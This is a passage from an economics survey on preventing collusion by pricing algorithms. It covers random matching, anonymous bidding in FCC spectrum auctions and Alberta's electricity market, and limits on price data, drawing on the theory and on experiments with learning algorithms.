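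Sellers that meet a low price may not pass the punishment on. A seller that has just met its first low price knows that most others still charge the high one. By keeping its own price high, it could slow the spread of low prices and protect its future profits. Pei (2023) sets out two answers to this problem in the lecture notes *Lecture 16*.

According to Kandori, sellers will pass the punishment on if charging a high price against a low one loses them enough profit. Camera and Gioffré calculate how large this loss must be to guarantee punishment at any δ. In the example with 20 sellers, a seller that kept its price high against an undercutter would have to earn 72 less than its Nash profit of 6, which is implausible in a market where collusion is worth only 10 per period. The required loss is smaller for less patient sellers, but they are also less able to collude.

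In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) instead made the punishment milder. All players watch a public random number, and when it falls in a certain range, everyone returns to cooperation. In the example with δ at 0.95, a chance of about one in ten per period of such a return would leave a seller just indifferent between undercutting and keeping to the high price. A seller that has already met a low price then prefers to charge the low price too, because one more seller doing so makes less difference once others already are.

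Very patient players do not need the random number. They can divide the periods into several separate games, played in rotation, so that a price war in one does not affect the others. If δ is 0.99 and there are 14 games, the discount factor between consecutive rounds of the same game is about 0.87, which is low enough to make permanent punishment credible.

These results concern the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In other games, a victim may expect to lose money by punishing unless it believes that the contagion has already spread widely. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, avoid this problem with an initial trust-building phase. Deviations during this phase trigger punishment only later, when victims can believe that many others have also been infected.

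Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, prove the most general result, that the folk theorem holds for any fixed number of players who meet anonymously and at random. The players need no records, communication or public random numbers, and some pairs may meet more often than others. The only restriction on the game is "full dimensionality", which roughly means that each player's payoff can vary independently of the others'.

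Their proof relies on individual incentives as well as collective punishment. The plan might, for instance, let one player defect for a block of periods while everyone else cooperates. If a second player defects, the others meet defection about twice as often as planned and can detect this statistically without knowing who is responsible. Wolitzky calls the construction "rather complicated" and doubts that large anonymous groups could really cooperate on so little information.

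### Sellers that always charge a low price

All these schemes assume that every player follows the plan. Ellison noted that contagion would fail if a single "crazy" player always defected, since that player would keep restarting the punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove a much broader result, which they call an anti-folk theorem. Applied to sellers with a high and a low price, its assumptions are:

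- A seller's profit depends on its own price and on how many others charge each price, but not on who they are.
- Some sellers may be committed to the low price in every period. Their number is uncertain, so that any particular number is almost as likely as the next one up.
- Whenever one seller charges the low price and another the high price, the first can expect to earn more.

As the number of sellers grows, every Nash equilibrium approaches one in which everybody charges the low price. This holds no matter how patient the sellers are, even if they can see every past action.

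In the proof, an ordinary seller imitates a committed one. To everyone else, the market then looks as if it contained, say, 201 committed sellers instead of 200. Since both numbers are about equally likely, the others cannot respond very differently, so the imitator earns almost as much as a committed seller. Committed sellers earn more than ordinary ones whenever the ordinary ones charge the high price. An ordinary seller would therefore gain by imitating unless ordinary sellers almost always charged the low price already.

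The theorem is of little use for small markets. Suppose each seller has an independent 10% chance of being committed, and a seller that charges the high price when its competitor charges the low one earns 3. With 2,000 sellers, the theorem implies that ordinary sellers charge the high price at most about 15% of the time. With 20 sellers it sets no limit, although simple contagion would still break down if even one of them were committed.

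Matching must also be fairly even. In the example, the proof works only if the most frequent pairing is less than 1.5 times as likely as the least frequent. A platform that matches by location would easily exceed that ratio.

If sellers recognise each other, each pair can run its own grim trigger, the scheme with the threshold of 0.96, and a few committed sellers do not harm the rest. According to Wolitzky's survey, this scheme fails when there are too many sellers relative to their patience, and committed sellers then rule out every other scheme unless sellers can tell each other about third parties. Such gossip makes cooperation possible again in much larger groups. A platform that published each seller's past prices could have the same effect.

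Sellers might also avoid large pools by specialising in niches where they meet only a few rivals. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) note in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, an earlier version of their work, that communities can preserve cooperation by splitting into small groups, though they lose some gains from trade. More generally, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) show in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* that cooperation in a large group survives committed defectors only if the group can punish a defector without punishing everyone else as severely.

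### Which assumptions fit pricing algorithms

Committed sellers are easy to imagine in a real market. A shop that adds a low fixed margin to its costs is one example. Another is the small language model that Tran and Yu trained against copies of itself, which used a low fixed markup. Sugaya and Wolitzky suggest that committed firms might be unaware that the others are trying to collude.

Contagion works less well for learning algorithms, because the algorithms undercut by accident when they explore. If each of 20 algorithms tries a random price in 1% of periods, at least one does so in 18% of periods. Ellison's milder punishments tolerate a little of this noise, but Wolitzky points out that they do not work in large populations if the expected number of errors per period stays the same as the population grows. Deb and colleagues' scheme is even more demanding, because players have to share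 a detailed timetable, and it is hard to see how separate programs would arrive at one by trial and error.

Experiments with people also give some support to random matching. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory, players in fixed pairs came to cooperate as they gained experience, but players matched at random did not.

Both kinds of theorem describe equilibria, however, which learning algorithms do not always reach.

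### Trained algorithms and unfamiliar rivals

The closest experimental evidence comes from algorithms that learn with one rival and are then paired with another. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of Q-learning algorithms in a market modelled on the one in Calvano and colleagues' study and obtained a profit gain index of 0.70 to 0.87, depending on costs. They then paired algorithms from separate training sessions. With costs unchanged and learning switched off, profits fell to about the Nash level and stayed there.

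The algorithms had fitted their strategies too closely to their training partners. Two pairs could settle on the same high price and still punish undercuts in different ways. Some pairs returned to the high price from any starting point, while others could get stuck at lower prices. Once the researchers mixed the pairs, one algorithm's route back to high prices no longer matched the other's. The index fell by 72% on average when an algorithm faced a rival whose costs differed from those of its training partner.

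When the algorithms could keep learning, they returned to fairly high profits, but so slowly that Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt this relearning would be feasible in a real market. The original training had taken more than two million rounds on average.

The results were less encouraging for random matching when the researchers gave each algorithm only its own previous price, not its rival's. In markets with higher costs, these algorithms still learned to earn well above the Nash level, and they earned virtually the same against unfamiliar rivals. An algorithm without its rival's price cannot respond directly to an undercut, so changing its opponents may make little difference. Eschenbaum and colleagues warn that firms could make collusion robust by coordinating on such design choices, even if each then trained its software alone.

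More recent work suggests that matching firms with unfamiliar rivals may not prevent collusion for long. Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in pairs, then asked which kind of policy and which learning rate a rational firm would choose when facing an unfamiliar rival. When both firms had a cost of 1, there was an equilibrium in which both chose very fast learning and policies that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit. The profit gain index after 10,000 rounds was about 0.70 in this equilibrium and about 0.50 in another, in which firms chose among several policies at random. At one price change every 15 minutes, 10,000 rounds take about three months. In earlier tests, collusion took around 40,000 rounds to return, or about 14 months at the same pace.

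Collusion did not persist when one firm's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8. The lower-cost firm chose a competitive policy because it had more to gain from undercutting. Real competitors seldom have identical costs, so the results for equal costs may overstate the risk of collusion.

Language models may carry over collusive behavior from earlier interactions. Luo and colleagues found that models with a more collusive history before the test tended to keep or return to high prices, even after being exploited by a rival.

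A platform that reshuffled competitors every few months would therefore give fast-learning software time to start colluding again. Reshuffling them for every sale would leave it no time to adapt to a particular rival, but the algorithms might learn a strategy that does well against the whole population of competitors. Neither study tests this, because in both, each algorithm keeps its new rival for thousands of rounds. A direct test would draw new pairs in every period while the algorithms were still learning.

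### Where platforms could use it, and what it costs

Random matching is possible only where someone other than the buyer decides which sellers compete. When a client asks for quotes on a bond, a trading platform could choose at random which dealers receive the request. An advertising exchange could vary which advertisers bid for each slot, although collusion there would lower prices because the advertisers are the buyers. A freight or taxi service could offer each job to a few randomly chosen drivers. The rule makes no sense for petrol stations, which have fixed locations, or for an online shop where buyers want to see every offer.

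Even where random matching is possible, distance limits how many competitors can be matched. A taxi service with thousands of drivers may have only four near a given passenger. If the same four keep competing in pairs and only victims punish, the threshold for δ is 0.79 instead of 0.96.

The main drawback of random matching is that the lowest-cost seller often doesn't get to compete. Suppose that 20 sellers have costs spread evenly between 5 and 9, and that the invited seller with the lowest cost wins the sale. If all 20 compete, the winner's cost averages 5.19. If the platform invites two at random, it averages 6.33, so each sale wastes 1.14 on average. Inviting five reduces the waste to 0.48 but makes sellers more likely to meet again soon. A seller that undercuts its four rivals in a group of five has a 65% chance of facing at least one of them the next time it competes, compared with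 5% when sellers compete in pairs.

Small groups also weaken ordinary competition. If the sellers' products differ, the one-shot Nash price is usually higher with two sellers than with 20, so buyers could pay more even if the rule eliminated collusion.

Random matching also disrupts lasting relationships. If the platform sends each request to two of 20 sellers, a buyer reaches its usual supplier only one time in ten. The supplier then has less reason to learn what the buyer needs or to treat it well in the hope of future orders. A platform could let the buyer keep the relationship by always inviting the usual supplier and drawing only its competitor at random. The supplier would still seldom face the same competitor twice in a row.

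## Anonymous bidding in spectrum and electricity auctions

Under an anonymity rule, an auctioneer or exchange publishes offers but not who made them. Unlike random matching, the rule keeps the same competitors facing each other, but they cannot tell which of them made a particular offer. The best-documented cases are American spectrum auctions and the electricity market in Alberta, Canada. In both, the authorities worried about tacit collusion between people rather than algorithms.

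### Price wars without names

Sellers can start a price war against everyone without knowing who undercut them. In a market of ten, the other nine can respond to an anonymous low price by switching to the one-shot Nash price. The undercutter loses as much as it would if they knew its identity, so the threshold for δ in the first section's example stays at 5/9. With only two sellers, anonymity does not hide the undercutter, because the seller that did not undercut knows the other did.

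Knowing rivals' identities helps firms collude when they can punish a specific rival. A bidder can drive up the price of the one licence that a particular rival wants, and a dealer can refuse to trade with a particular colleague. These punishments harm only their target, whereas a price war among ten sellers also harms the nine that did nothing wrong. Knowing identities also helps firms divide a market, because each firm needs to know which customers or licences the others regard as theirs.

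In theory, firms can punish a single deviator even without names. Yoon (1999) proves in *A Folk Theorem under Anonymity* that the folk theorem still holds if players see everyone's actions but not who took them. The proof relies on the deviator knowing what it did. After a firm undercuts, it takes the role of the punished player and the others punish it without knowing which firm it is. If the deviator refuses its role, the others see an action that does not fit, and the punishment starts over. If it accepts, collusion eventually resumes, with the deviator on slightly worse terms than the others.

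The theorem requires at least three interchangeable players, meaning that swapping two rivals' actions does not change anyone else's profit. Every player must also see the complete list of actions without noise. Under these conditions, players need no more patience than in the usual folk theorem. Yoon contrasts this with earlier work in which players see only a noisy aggregate, such as a market price, and collusion disappears as the number of players grows because one player's action barely affects what the others see. Anonymity alone is therefore a weak defence against collusion if every offer remains visible.

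### Coded and retaliatory bids for spectrum

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, began auctioning radio spectrum in 1994. It sold many regional licences at once, and bidding stayed open on all of them until a round passed without a new bid. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Buyers could collude by dividing up the licences while prices were still low.

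*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how USWest and McLeod competed for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. McLeod also held the highest bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. USWest suddenly bid $313,378 for Waterloo, and the last three digits showed McLeod that the bid was retaliation for competing in Rochester. McLeod paid $58,000 more to retake Waterloo and bid for Rochester again. USWest then bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences and raised its own bid for Rochester, which it won.

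To find out how common retaliatory bidding was, Cramton and Schwartz examined all 23,157 bids in an auction of 1,479 licences that ran from August 1996 to January 1997. They used a computer program to find bidders that had just lost the lead on one licence and then outbid the rival that had taken it in a market where they had shown no recent interest. They checked 559 candidates by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 of them with coded bids. In 19 bouts, the retaliating bidder won the licence it wanted.

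Six of the 153 bidders used these signals regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population. On two of the three frequency blocks, they paid $2.52 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for other bidders. The gap narrowed to $3.06 against $4.41 after adjusting for differences between markets and for one company that paid unusually high prices. On the third block, where there was more competition, the unadjusted prices were nearly equal.

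Yet licences won after retaliation were only slightly cheaper than expected. Cramton and Schwartz put the direct loss at $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. They suspect the indirect loss was larger, because bidders retaliate where a contest has already raised the price, and when a threat works there is no retaliation to count. The advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that a few retaliatory bids are enough to give a bidder a reputation that deters others. But the six bidders may also have paid less for unrelated reasons, such as skill at finding licences that few others wanted.

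The FCC's first step, starting with its sixteenth auction, was to make bidders choose bids from a short menu instead of typing them in. This stopped them from hiding codes in their bids and from adding extra zeros by mistake. Bidders could still retaliate against each other because their names were public. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) gives an example from 2006. After Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii, T-Mobile bid for a licence in Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led for more than 50 rounds. It was T-Mobile's only bid for that licence in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid for Hawaii again.

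The FCC had considered anonymity for that auction but kept the names public because it expected enough competition. In its 2008 auction of the 700 MHz band, it published only the highest bid on each licence after each round. It withheld bidders' names, all lower bids and each bidder's eligibility (the total amount of spectrum it could still bid for) until the auction ended.

Bajari and Yeo counted apparent retaliation in both auctions, using successively stricter tests:

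| What counts as retaliation | 2006, names public | 2008, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A bidder loses the lead and soon outbids the same rival on a licence it had not sought before | 317 | 275 |
| Also, only one rival and one licence fit the pattern | 136 | 78 |
| Also, the bidder keeps retaliating while the rival persists | 103 | 67 |
| Also, the bidder leaves that licence alone when the rival stops | 38 | 17 |

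On the strictest test, retaliation fell from 38 bouts in 2006 to 17 in 2008. The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, so the rate fell more steeply, from 2.3 to 0.5 bouts per thousand bids. Bidders in 2008 could not see who had outbid them, so most of the 17 bouts were probably coincidences or guesses. If coincidences were equally common per bid in 2006, they would account for about eight of that year's 38 bouts.

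The comparison covers only two auctions, with different licences and bidders, and Bajari and Yeo do not treat it as conclusive. They also found that jump bids, which exceed the required minimum by more than 5%, almost vanished in 2008. Anonymity can explain little of this, because the FCC permitted only one bid amount for most licences. The fall in retaliation is better evidence that anonymity had an effect, since bidders must know who a particular rival is to retaliate against it.

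### Recognisable offers in Alberta

Alberta's electricity market is closer to algorithmic pricing because the same firms compete every hour. Generating companies offer blocks of electricity at prices from $0 to $999.99 per megawatt-hour. The system operator accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand, and the last accepted offer sets the price for everyone. Companies may revise their prices until two hours before each hour begins.

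Until 2017, the operator published all offers, without names, in the Historical Trading Report about ten minutes after each hour. A company could read the offers for 5 to 6 a.m. at 6.10 and respond in its offers for the hour starting at 9 a.m. The consultancy CRA (2011) warned the province's market monitor that such data could help companies signal price increases and detect deviations. In August 2013, the monitor alleged that companies were "tagging" their offers with patterns that revealed their identity and using the report to coordinate on higher prices.

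Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, found such patterns by inspecting the data. On the first day of a month, TransCanada's prices ended in 6, 15, 24, 33, 42, 51 or 60 cents. The endings changed each day and repeated after a week. Between January 2011 and June 2013, 86.5% of its offers above $100 fitted this pattern. A rival that attributed every matching offer to TransCanada would have been right 82 to 87% of the time, depending on the rival. The pattern stopped in August 2013, when the monitor published its allegations.

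Another company, Capital Power, sometimes submitted a ladder of at least four offers exactly $1 apart. When it used a ladder in peak hours, it priced about 55% of its electricity above $800, compared with less than 25% in other peak hours. But the ladder did not reliably identify Capital Power, because another company, ATCO, often made similar offers. Most large rivals that attributed a ladder to Capital Power would have been right only about a third of the time.

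Brown and colleagues then tested whether companies responded to the published offers. They looked for hours in which a company suddenly moved electricity to prices above $100, and controlled for unexpected changes in demand, wind and import capacity. The earliest a company could respond to the report was four hours after its rivals' moves. At that point, ATCO was 2.5 percentage points more likely to make a similar move and Capital Power 2.2 points more likely, compared with average rates of 12.1% and 6.2%. Evidence that companies responded differently to particular rivals was weaker, and only ATCO's differences were jointly significant.

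These companies were following price increases rather than punishing price cuts. Anonymity does little to prevent this, because a company that leads a price increase wants its rivals to recognise it. A company that undercuts its rivals would rather stay anonymous, but they may identify it by elimination if they can recognise everyone else's offers.

High prices alone do not show that the companies were colluding, because Alberta lets each generator use its own market power to recover the cost of its plants. Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas (2021), in *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, studied the report's effect on that kind of market power and found that publication raised prices. Brown and Eckert (2022), however, found profits higher than the companies could have earned by acting independently. The patterns may also have an innocent explanation, since traders could have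 used them to find their own offers in the report.

The Alberta Utilities Commission concluded in 2017 that publishing the report had increased market power under some conditions. It also accepted that companies could use the data for signalling, but did not find that they had coordinated in any specific instance. The operator stopped publishing the report that May.

### Teaching a program to recognise companies

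People find only simple patterns when they inspect offers by eye. Brown, Cajueiro and colleagues (2023) tested how well software could identify the companies in *Information and Transparency*, using about 870,000 offers from December 2012 to December 2013. The operator releases the names behind offers after 60 days, so a company always has older, labelled data to learn from.

The researchers took the position of one company at a time, such as ATCO. They trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that classifies by vote, on three months of named offers, without specifying which patterns to look for. They then used it to attribute each rival offer in a later month to TransCanada, Capital Power or "other". The inputs were the size of the offer, the dollars and cents of its price, how often that ending occurred in the same hour, and how the offer compared with the next higher and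 lower ones.

Before the monitor's allegations, the program was right 86% of the time on average, but a program that always answered "other" would have been right 63% of the time from ATCO's position in May 2013. The share of offers attributed to TransCanada that really were TransCanada's is a more informative measure. It fell from over 80% in July to under 50% in September, after TransCanada had begun to use seemingly random price endings. By November it was rising again, because the training data now included offers in the new style.

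Even with random price endings, the companies were still recognisable by their other habits. The researchers shuffled one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. From ATCO's position, shuffling the sizes of offers before the allegations reduced accuracy by 11.8 percentage points, and shuffling the frequency of price endings reduced it by 3.5. After the allegations, sizes still mattered almost as much, but the frequency of endings no longer helped. Sizes often reflect a company's power stations, so they can identify a company that isn't trying to be recognised. In the earlier inspection of high-priced offers, for example, 92% of blocks of exactly 51 megawatt-hours came from Capital Power.

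### Anonymous quotes on Nasdaq

On Nasdaq, market makers' official quotes carried their names, so other dealers could see who had broken the convention, described earlier, of avoiding odd eighths of a dollar. By the late 1990s, dealers could also post orders anonymously on electronic communication networks, private trading systems linked to Nasdaq.

Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) found that market makers were more likely to use odd price steps, and to narrow the spread, when they posted anonymously, as one would expect if they feared retaliation for undercutting under their own names. But dealers chose where to post each order. They may have used the anonymous networks when they were eager to trade and would have offered a better price anyway, or when they wanted to conceal their holdings. Anonymity also protected them from punishments that don't involve a price war, such as other dealers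 refusing to do business with them.

### What carries over to algorithms

Pricing software can carry out the simplest form of punishment without identifying which rival cut its price. In Calvano and colleagues' experiment, each algorithm recorded every seller's last price separately, which gives 3,375 possible situations with three sellers and 15 prices. An algorithm that could not tell its two rivals apart would have only 1,800 situations to learn about, and could still respond to a low price. Anonymity might therefore even help such algorithms learn to collude faster. An algorithm that stores its own last price can also determine whether it was the one that undercut, as Yoon's argument requires, but his scheme of roles would be hard to discover by trial and error.

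Pricing software would have to recognise a particular rival before it could punish that rival. The Alberta study makes such recognition plausible wherever sellers have stable habits and past offers eventually become public with names attached. Pricing software also follows patterns, such as a fixed markup, a way of rounding or a regular time for changing prices. A firm could use a separate program to infer each rival's likely identity and feed the result into its pricing algorithm.

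Recognition would not have to be very accurate. Suppose that, in the first section's example, sellers always notice an undercut, guess who was responsible and permanently punish only that seller. If they guess correctly with probability *a*, collusion holds when 5 ≤ 4*a* × δ/(1 − δ):

| Chance of punishing the right seller | Lowest δ for collusion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.56 |
| 86% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.71 |
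| 10% | 0.93 |

Anonymity thus makes a large difference only if it reduces recognition almost to guesswork.

It is less certain that the software would then learn to use what it recognises. Retaliating against one rival costs money before it brings any benefit, so software may try it too rarely to learn that it works, as happened with price wars in Tran and Yu's training runs. Deliberate tagging is even harder to learn by trial and error, because a tag earns nothing until others respond to it. A language model might come up with tagging without having to learn it that way, or a programmer might build it in. No published experiment appears to test whether pricing algorithms develop tags or retaliate against rivals they have learned to recognise.

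A regulator could make it harder for bidders to recognize each other by restricting the form of offers as well as hiding names, as the FCC did with its menu of bids. An electricity market could require standard block sizes and whole-dollar prices. But whole-dollar prices would prevent bidders from undercutting each other by less than a dollar, and standard blocks would not suit every power station, since their sizes vary.

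### What anonymity costs

A bid is more informative when others know who made it. If an experienced phone company bids heavily for a licence, smaller bidders may reasonably conclude that the licence is valuable. Bajari and Yeo report that MetroPCS objected to the FCC's plan on these grounds, arguing that small companies rely on rivals' identities to reassure their lenders. Cramton, who had helped document the coded bids, argued on behalf of AT&T that anonymity would reduce efficiency. Verizon and Google supported the plan.

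In Alberta, generators defended the publication of anonymous offers because it helped them forecast prices. Brown, Eckert and Silveira (2025), in *Wholesale Price Prediction*, found that the offers improved forecasts under some conditions, but that the economic benefit was minimal. Losing this forecasting information therefore seems to have done little economic harm, and hiding only the generators' names would do even less.

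In securities markets, traders also want to know whether the other side can pay and whether it is likely to have better information. A clearing house that guarantees trades addresses only the first concern. A dealer that can't tell an index fund from a well-informed hedge fund has to offer both the same price, so the index fund may pay more than it would under its own name.

Hiding names also makes it harder for outsiders to detect collusion. Cramton and Schwartz could trace retaliation only because they knew who had made each bid. Releasing the names later solves this problem for a single auction, and the FCC did so in 2008. In a market that runs every hour, however, competitors could use the released names to recognise each other in later rounds. A regulator could lengthen the delay, or give the names only to researchers who agree to keep them confidential, but the public would then find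 it harder to check the researchers' conclusions.

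## Limits on what sellers learn about rivals' prices

Anonymous bidding hides who made an offer but not the offer. Authorities can also limit what sellers learn about each other's prices by delaying price data, publishing only averages or publishing nothing, and they can bar pricing software from using rivals' confidential data. In 1964, before sellers used pricing algorithms, the economist George Stigler argued that collusion tends to break down when sellers cannot see what their rivals really charge. Bans on using confidential data are a direct response to pricing software.

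### What each rule hides

| Rule | What sellers no longer observe | Effect on the incentive condition |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Rivals' current prices | Punishment starts later |
| Aggregation | Each rival's own price | Small undercuts are hard to notice, and the undercutter is hard to identify |
| Withholding | All rivals' prices | Sellers have to infer undercuts from their own sales |
| Ban on confidential data | Discounts, actual sale prices and unsold stock | Software can respond only to advertised prices |

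Delaying price information is the weakest of these rules in theory. In the first section's example, undercutting is profitable only if rivals learn of it more than about 5.9 years later.

Aggregate figures hide individual prices better when there are more sellers. If ten sellers charge 10 and one cuts its price to 9, the average falls to 9.90, which could easily be noise. With two sellers, the average falls to 9.50, and the seller that kept its price at 10 can work out what the other charged. *Information exchange in cartels* reports that Japan's competition authority refused to let the country's two producers of titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, exchange even aggregate figures.

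Sellers who can't see rivals' prices still see their own sales. If a price cut takes 30% of the customers of a seller's only rival, the loss is obvious to that rival. The same number of customers spread over nine rivals is about 3% of each one's sales, which is less than many shops' normal weekly variation.

These rules are hard to apply to online shops, because rivals' software can copy any price that buyers can read. They suit markets where buyers negotiate discounts in private, or where sellers learn each other's prices from an official database or a shared supplier.

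### Algorithms that see only a noisy price

*Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021), by the team behind the founding experiment, tests whether Q-learning algorithms can collude without seeing what their rivals do. It uses a market based on Green and Porter's model, in which two sellers with no production costs each choose an output between 70 and 105 units, in steps of 2.5. The price is 290 or 310, with equal probability, minus their combined output. Each seller produces 100 units in the one-shot Nash equilibrium and 75 under perfect collusion.

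The algorithms see only the previous period's price. If it is 20 lower than expected, either demand was weak or the rival produced 20 extra units. About a third of the possible prices are ambiguous in this way. To separate the effect of hiding outputs from the effect of unstable demand, the researchers ran four versions of the market, with these profit gain indices:

| What the algorithms see | Constant demand | Varying demand |
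|---|---|---|
| Both sellers' outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Only the market price | 0.90 | 0.76 |

When demand is constant, the price reveals the rival's output exactly, yet the algorithms colluded more when they saw only the price. One possible reason is that their tables shrink from 3,375 cells to 555, so they can explore each cell more thoroughly. Simpler data may therefore help algorithms collude if the data still reveal what rivals are doing.

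Calzolari and colleagues estimate that imperfect monitoring lowers the index by about 0.09, after allowing for this benefit and for the effect of unstable demand. But a regulator that hid outputs would cause both the harm and the benefit. In the market with varying demand, the index fell by a net of only about 0.03 before rounding, from 0.80 to 0.76. With much larger swings in demand, from 250 to 350, the index was 0.84 when the algorithms had data on outputs and 0.72 when they had data only on the price.

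The algorithms punished low prices much as Green and Porter's producers do. After a low price, they both produced more. This kept the next price low, but not quite as low, so the next increase in output was smaller, and the market gradually returned to collusion. The algorithms could therefore end a price war without remembering when it had started. Weak demand set off the same response as cheating. When demand varied more, the algorithms ignored moderate falls in price and reacted only to severe ones.

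Adding sellers reduced collusion only slowly. The collusion index fell to 0.73 with three sellers and 0.67 with four. With two sellers, the index rose to 0.87 when demand shocks tended to persist from one period to the next.

These results probably understate what secrecy could achieve in retail. In this market, everyone sells at the same price, which always reveals something about total output. A shop that cannot see its rivals' prices can learn about them only from its own sales. Bichler and colleagues found more encouraging evidence that language models priced more competitively when rivals' prices were hidden, although their test also condensed the price history.

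Hiding prices could also interfere with other remedies. Sivachandran and Paleja propose penalising algorithms that change their behaviour in response to a rival's deviation, but their method works only if the algorithms can observe what rivals do.

### Algorithms that punish themselves

An authority could let software receive rivals' prices but forbid it to base its own prices on them. The economist Joseph Harrington suggested in 2018 that this would be the right way to define a prohibited algorithm in Calvano and colleagues' simple market, though he did not recommend it for real markets.

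Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, showed that the ban can fail even in the simple market. He gave two Q-learning algorithms a choice of five prices and let each remember only its own previous price. Across 100 simulations, average prices and profits were closer to the monopoly level than to the Nash level. When Courthoud forced one algorithm to undercut, the other kept its price high because it could not see the undercut. The algorithm that had undercut then lowered its price further for a few periods, lost money and returned to the high price.

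Suppose such an algorithm earns 10 at its usual high price and 15 when it undercuts. In its table, the highest-rated response to its own undercut is a very low price, which earns 2. With δ at 0.95, undercutting is worth 15 + 0.95 × 2, or 16.9, over two periods, compared with 19.5 for keeping the price high, so the algorithm does not learn to undercut.

Undercutting in both periods would earn 29.25, because the rival never responds. But the algorithm can discover this only if it undercuts as an experiment and then experiments again in the next period, instead of making its usual response. If it experiments in one period out of 1,000, it does so twice in a row only about once in a million periods. Early in training, when experiments are common, the rival is also choosing prices at random, so the algorithm cannot learn how to exploit a rival that keeps its price high.

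Courthoud confirmed that the strategy is a mistake by freezing one algorithm and retraining the other from scratch. The retrained algorithm found a more profitable strategy. When the frozen algorithm always charged the one-shot Nash price, the retrained one found nothing better. A firm that had better software, or retrained its software at a different time from its rival, could therefore exploit this kind of collusion and break it.

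The high price in this experiment depends on punishment that does not come from the rival, so limits on what sellers observe about each other cannot remove that punishment. Eschenbaum and colleagues found a similar result for algorithms that remembered only their own prices, which makes it less likely that Courthoud's finding is an accident of his five-price market. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) notes that some theoretical models of sellers that ignore rivals' prices lead to the Nash price and others do not.

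### When more information hurts a cartel

Several real cartels took steps to hide information from their own members. Producers of isostatic graphite passed around a calculator, and each firm secretly added its sales, so that only the total was visible at the end. Members of the plasterboard and copper-tube cartels reported their figures to an intermediary, which returned only totals. These practices are puzzling if transparency always helps collusion.

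Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018) explain this in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* by pointing out that information also helps a member cheat. In their model, each firm has a home market, where its costs are lowest, and the cartel's members agree to stay out of each other's home markets. A firm notices at once if another firm invades its home market, so it does not need detailed data to detect cheating. It also does not need data on foreign markets to set the best price at home, so it could use such data only to plan an invasion.

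Suppose demand in each foreign market is either 4 − *p* or 3 − *p*, with equal probability. The home firm has no costs and charges the monopoly price, which is 2 when demand is high and 1.50 when it is low. An invader has a cost of 1 per unit. If it knows the price in each market, it can charge just under that price and earn about 2 when demand is high and about 0.75 when it is low, for an average of about 1.375 per market.

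If the invader knows only total sales across all markets, it has to charge the same price everywhere. At just under 1.50 it wins every market but earns less than it could in the strong ones, and at just under 2 it wins only the strong ones. Either way, its average gain is about 1. Detailed data raise the reward for cheating by more than a third and leave the punishment unchanged, so the firms have to be more patient to sustain the agreement.

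A bidding ring can gain from secrecy in a similar way. If members know that the chosen winner will bid 100 for a contract, another member can bid 99 and take it. But if the winner secretly picks a bid between 90 and 100, a cheat has to bid below 90 to be sure of winning. According to *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (2026), which studies the records of a real ring, random secret bids may increase members' profits by about 56%.

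A regulator that replaced detailed data with industry totals could therefore help a cartel that divides up markets. But Sugaya and Wolitzky's result depends on firms being able to detect every invasion. When detection is imperfect, an intermediate amount of information can be best for the cartel. Another of their results shows that transparency helps collusion in standard models where demand is linear and firms choose outputs or sell differentiated products. Those models are closer to the markets in most algorithm experiments.

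Information about customers can also both help and hinder collusion. Peiseler, Rasch and Shekhar, in *Imperfect information, algorithmic price discrimination, and collusion*, studied firms that charge customers different prices based on noisy signals of their preferences. As the signals become more precise, collusion first becomes easier to sustain and then harder.

### What happened when governments published prices

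The best field evidence comes from governments that made prices more visible, usually to help buyers. In October 1993, Denmark's Competition Council decided to publish what individual producers charged for ready-mixed concrete. Producers had been giving builders secret discounts, often of more than 25% off the list price. The Council collected invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants and published them roughly once a quarter, typically three months late.

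Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination*, found that prices of these grades rose by 15 to 20% within a year, while inflation was 1 to 2%. The clearest change was around Aarhus, Denmark, where four plants in the sample supplied most of the market. Their prices rose by 20 to 25% between April and July 1994, shortly after the first figures appeared. The plants' prices differed from the average by as much as 30% before publication, but later by 2 to 4%, and the largest discounts disappeared.

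The recovery in construction at the time seems unlikely to explain such a jump. Concrete production was still below its 1991 level, plants had plenty of spare capacity, and cement became cheaper. Prices also rose less in Copenhagen, where the sample covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where plants had few close competitors. Both differences would make sense if publication had helped rivals monitor each other.

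Albaek and colleagues had no comparison group and data for only seven dates, all after the Council's decision, because the Council refused to share earlier data. The Council came to doubt the policy, noting that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen, and ended publication in 1996. If Albaek and colleagues are right, producers used the data to coordinate despite a three-month delay.

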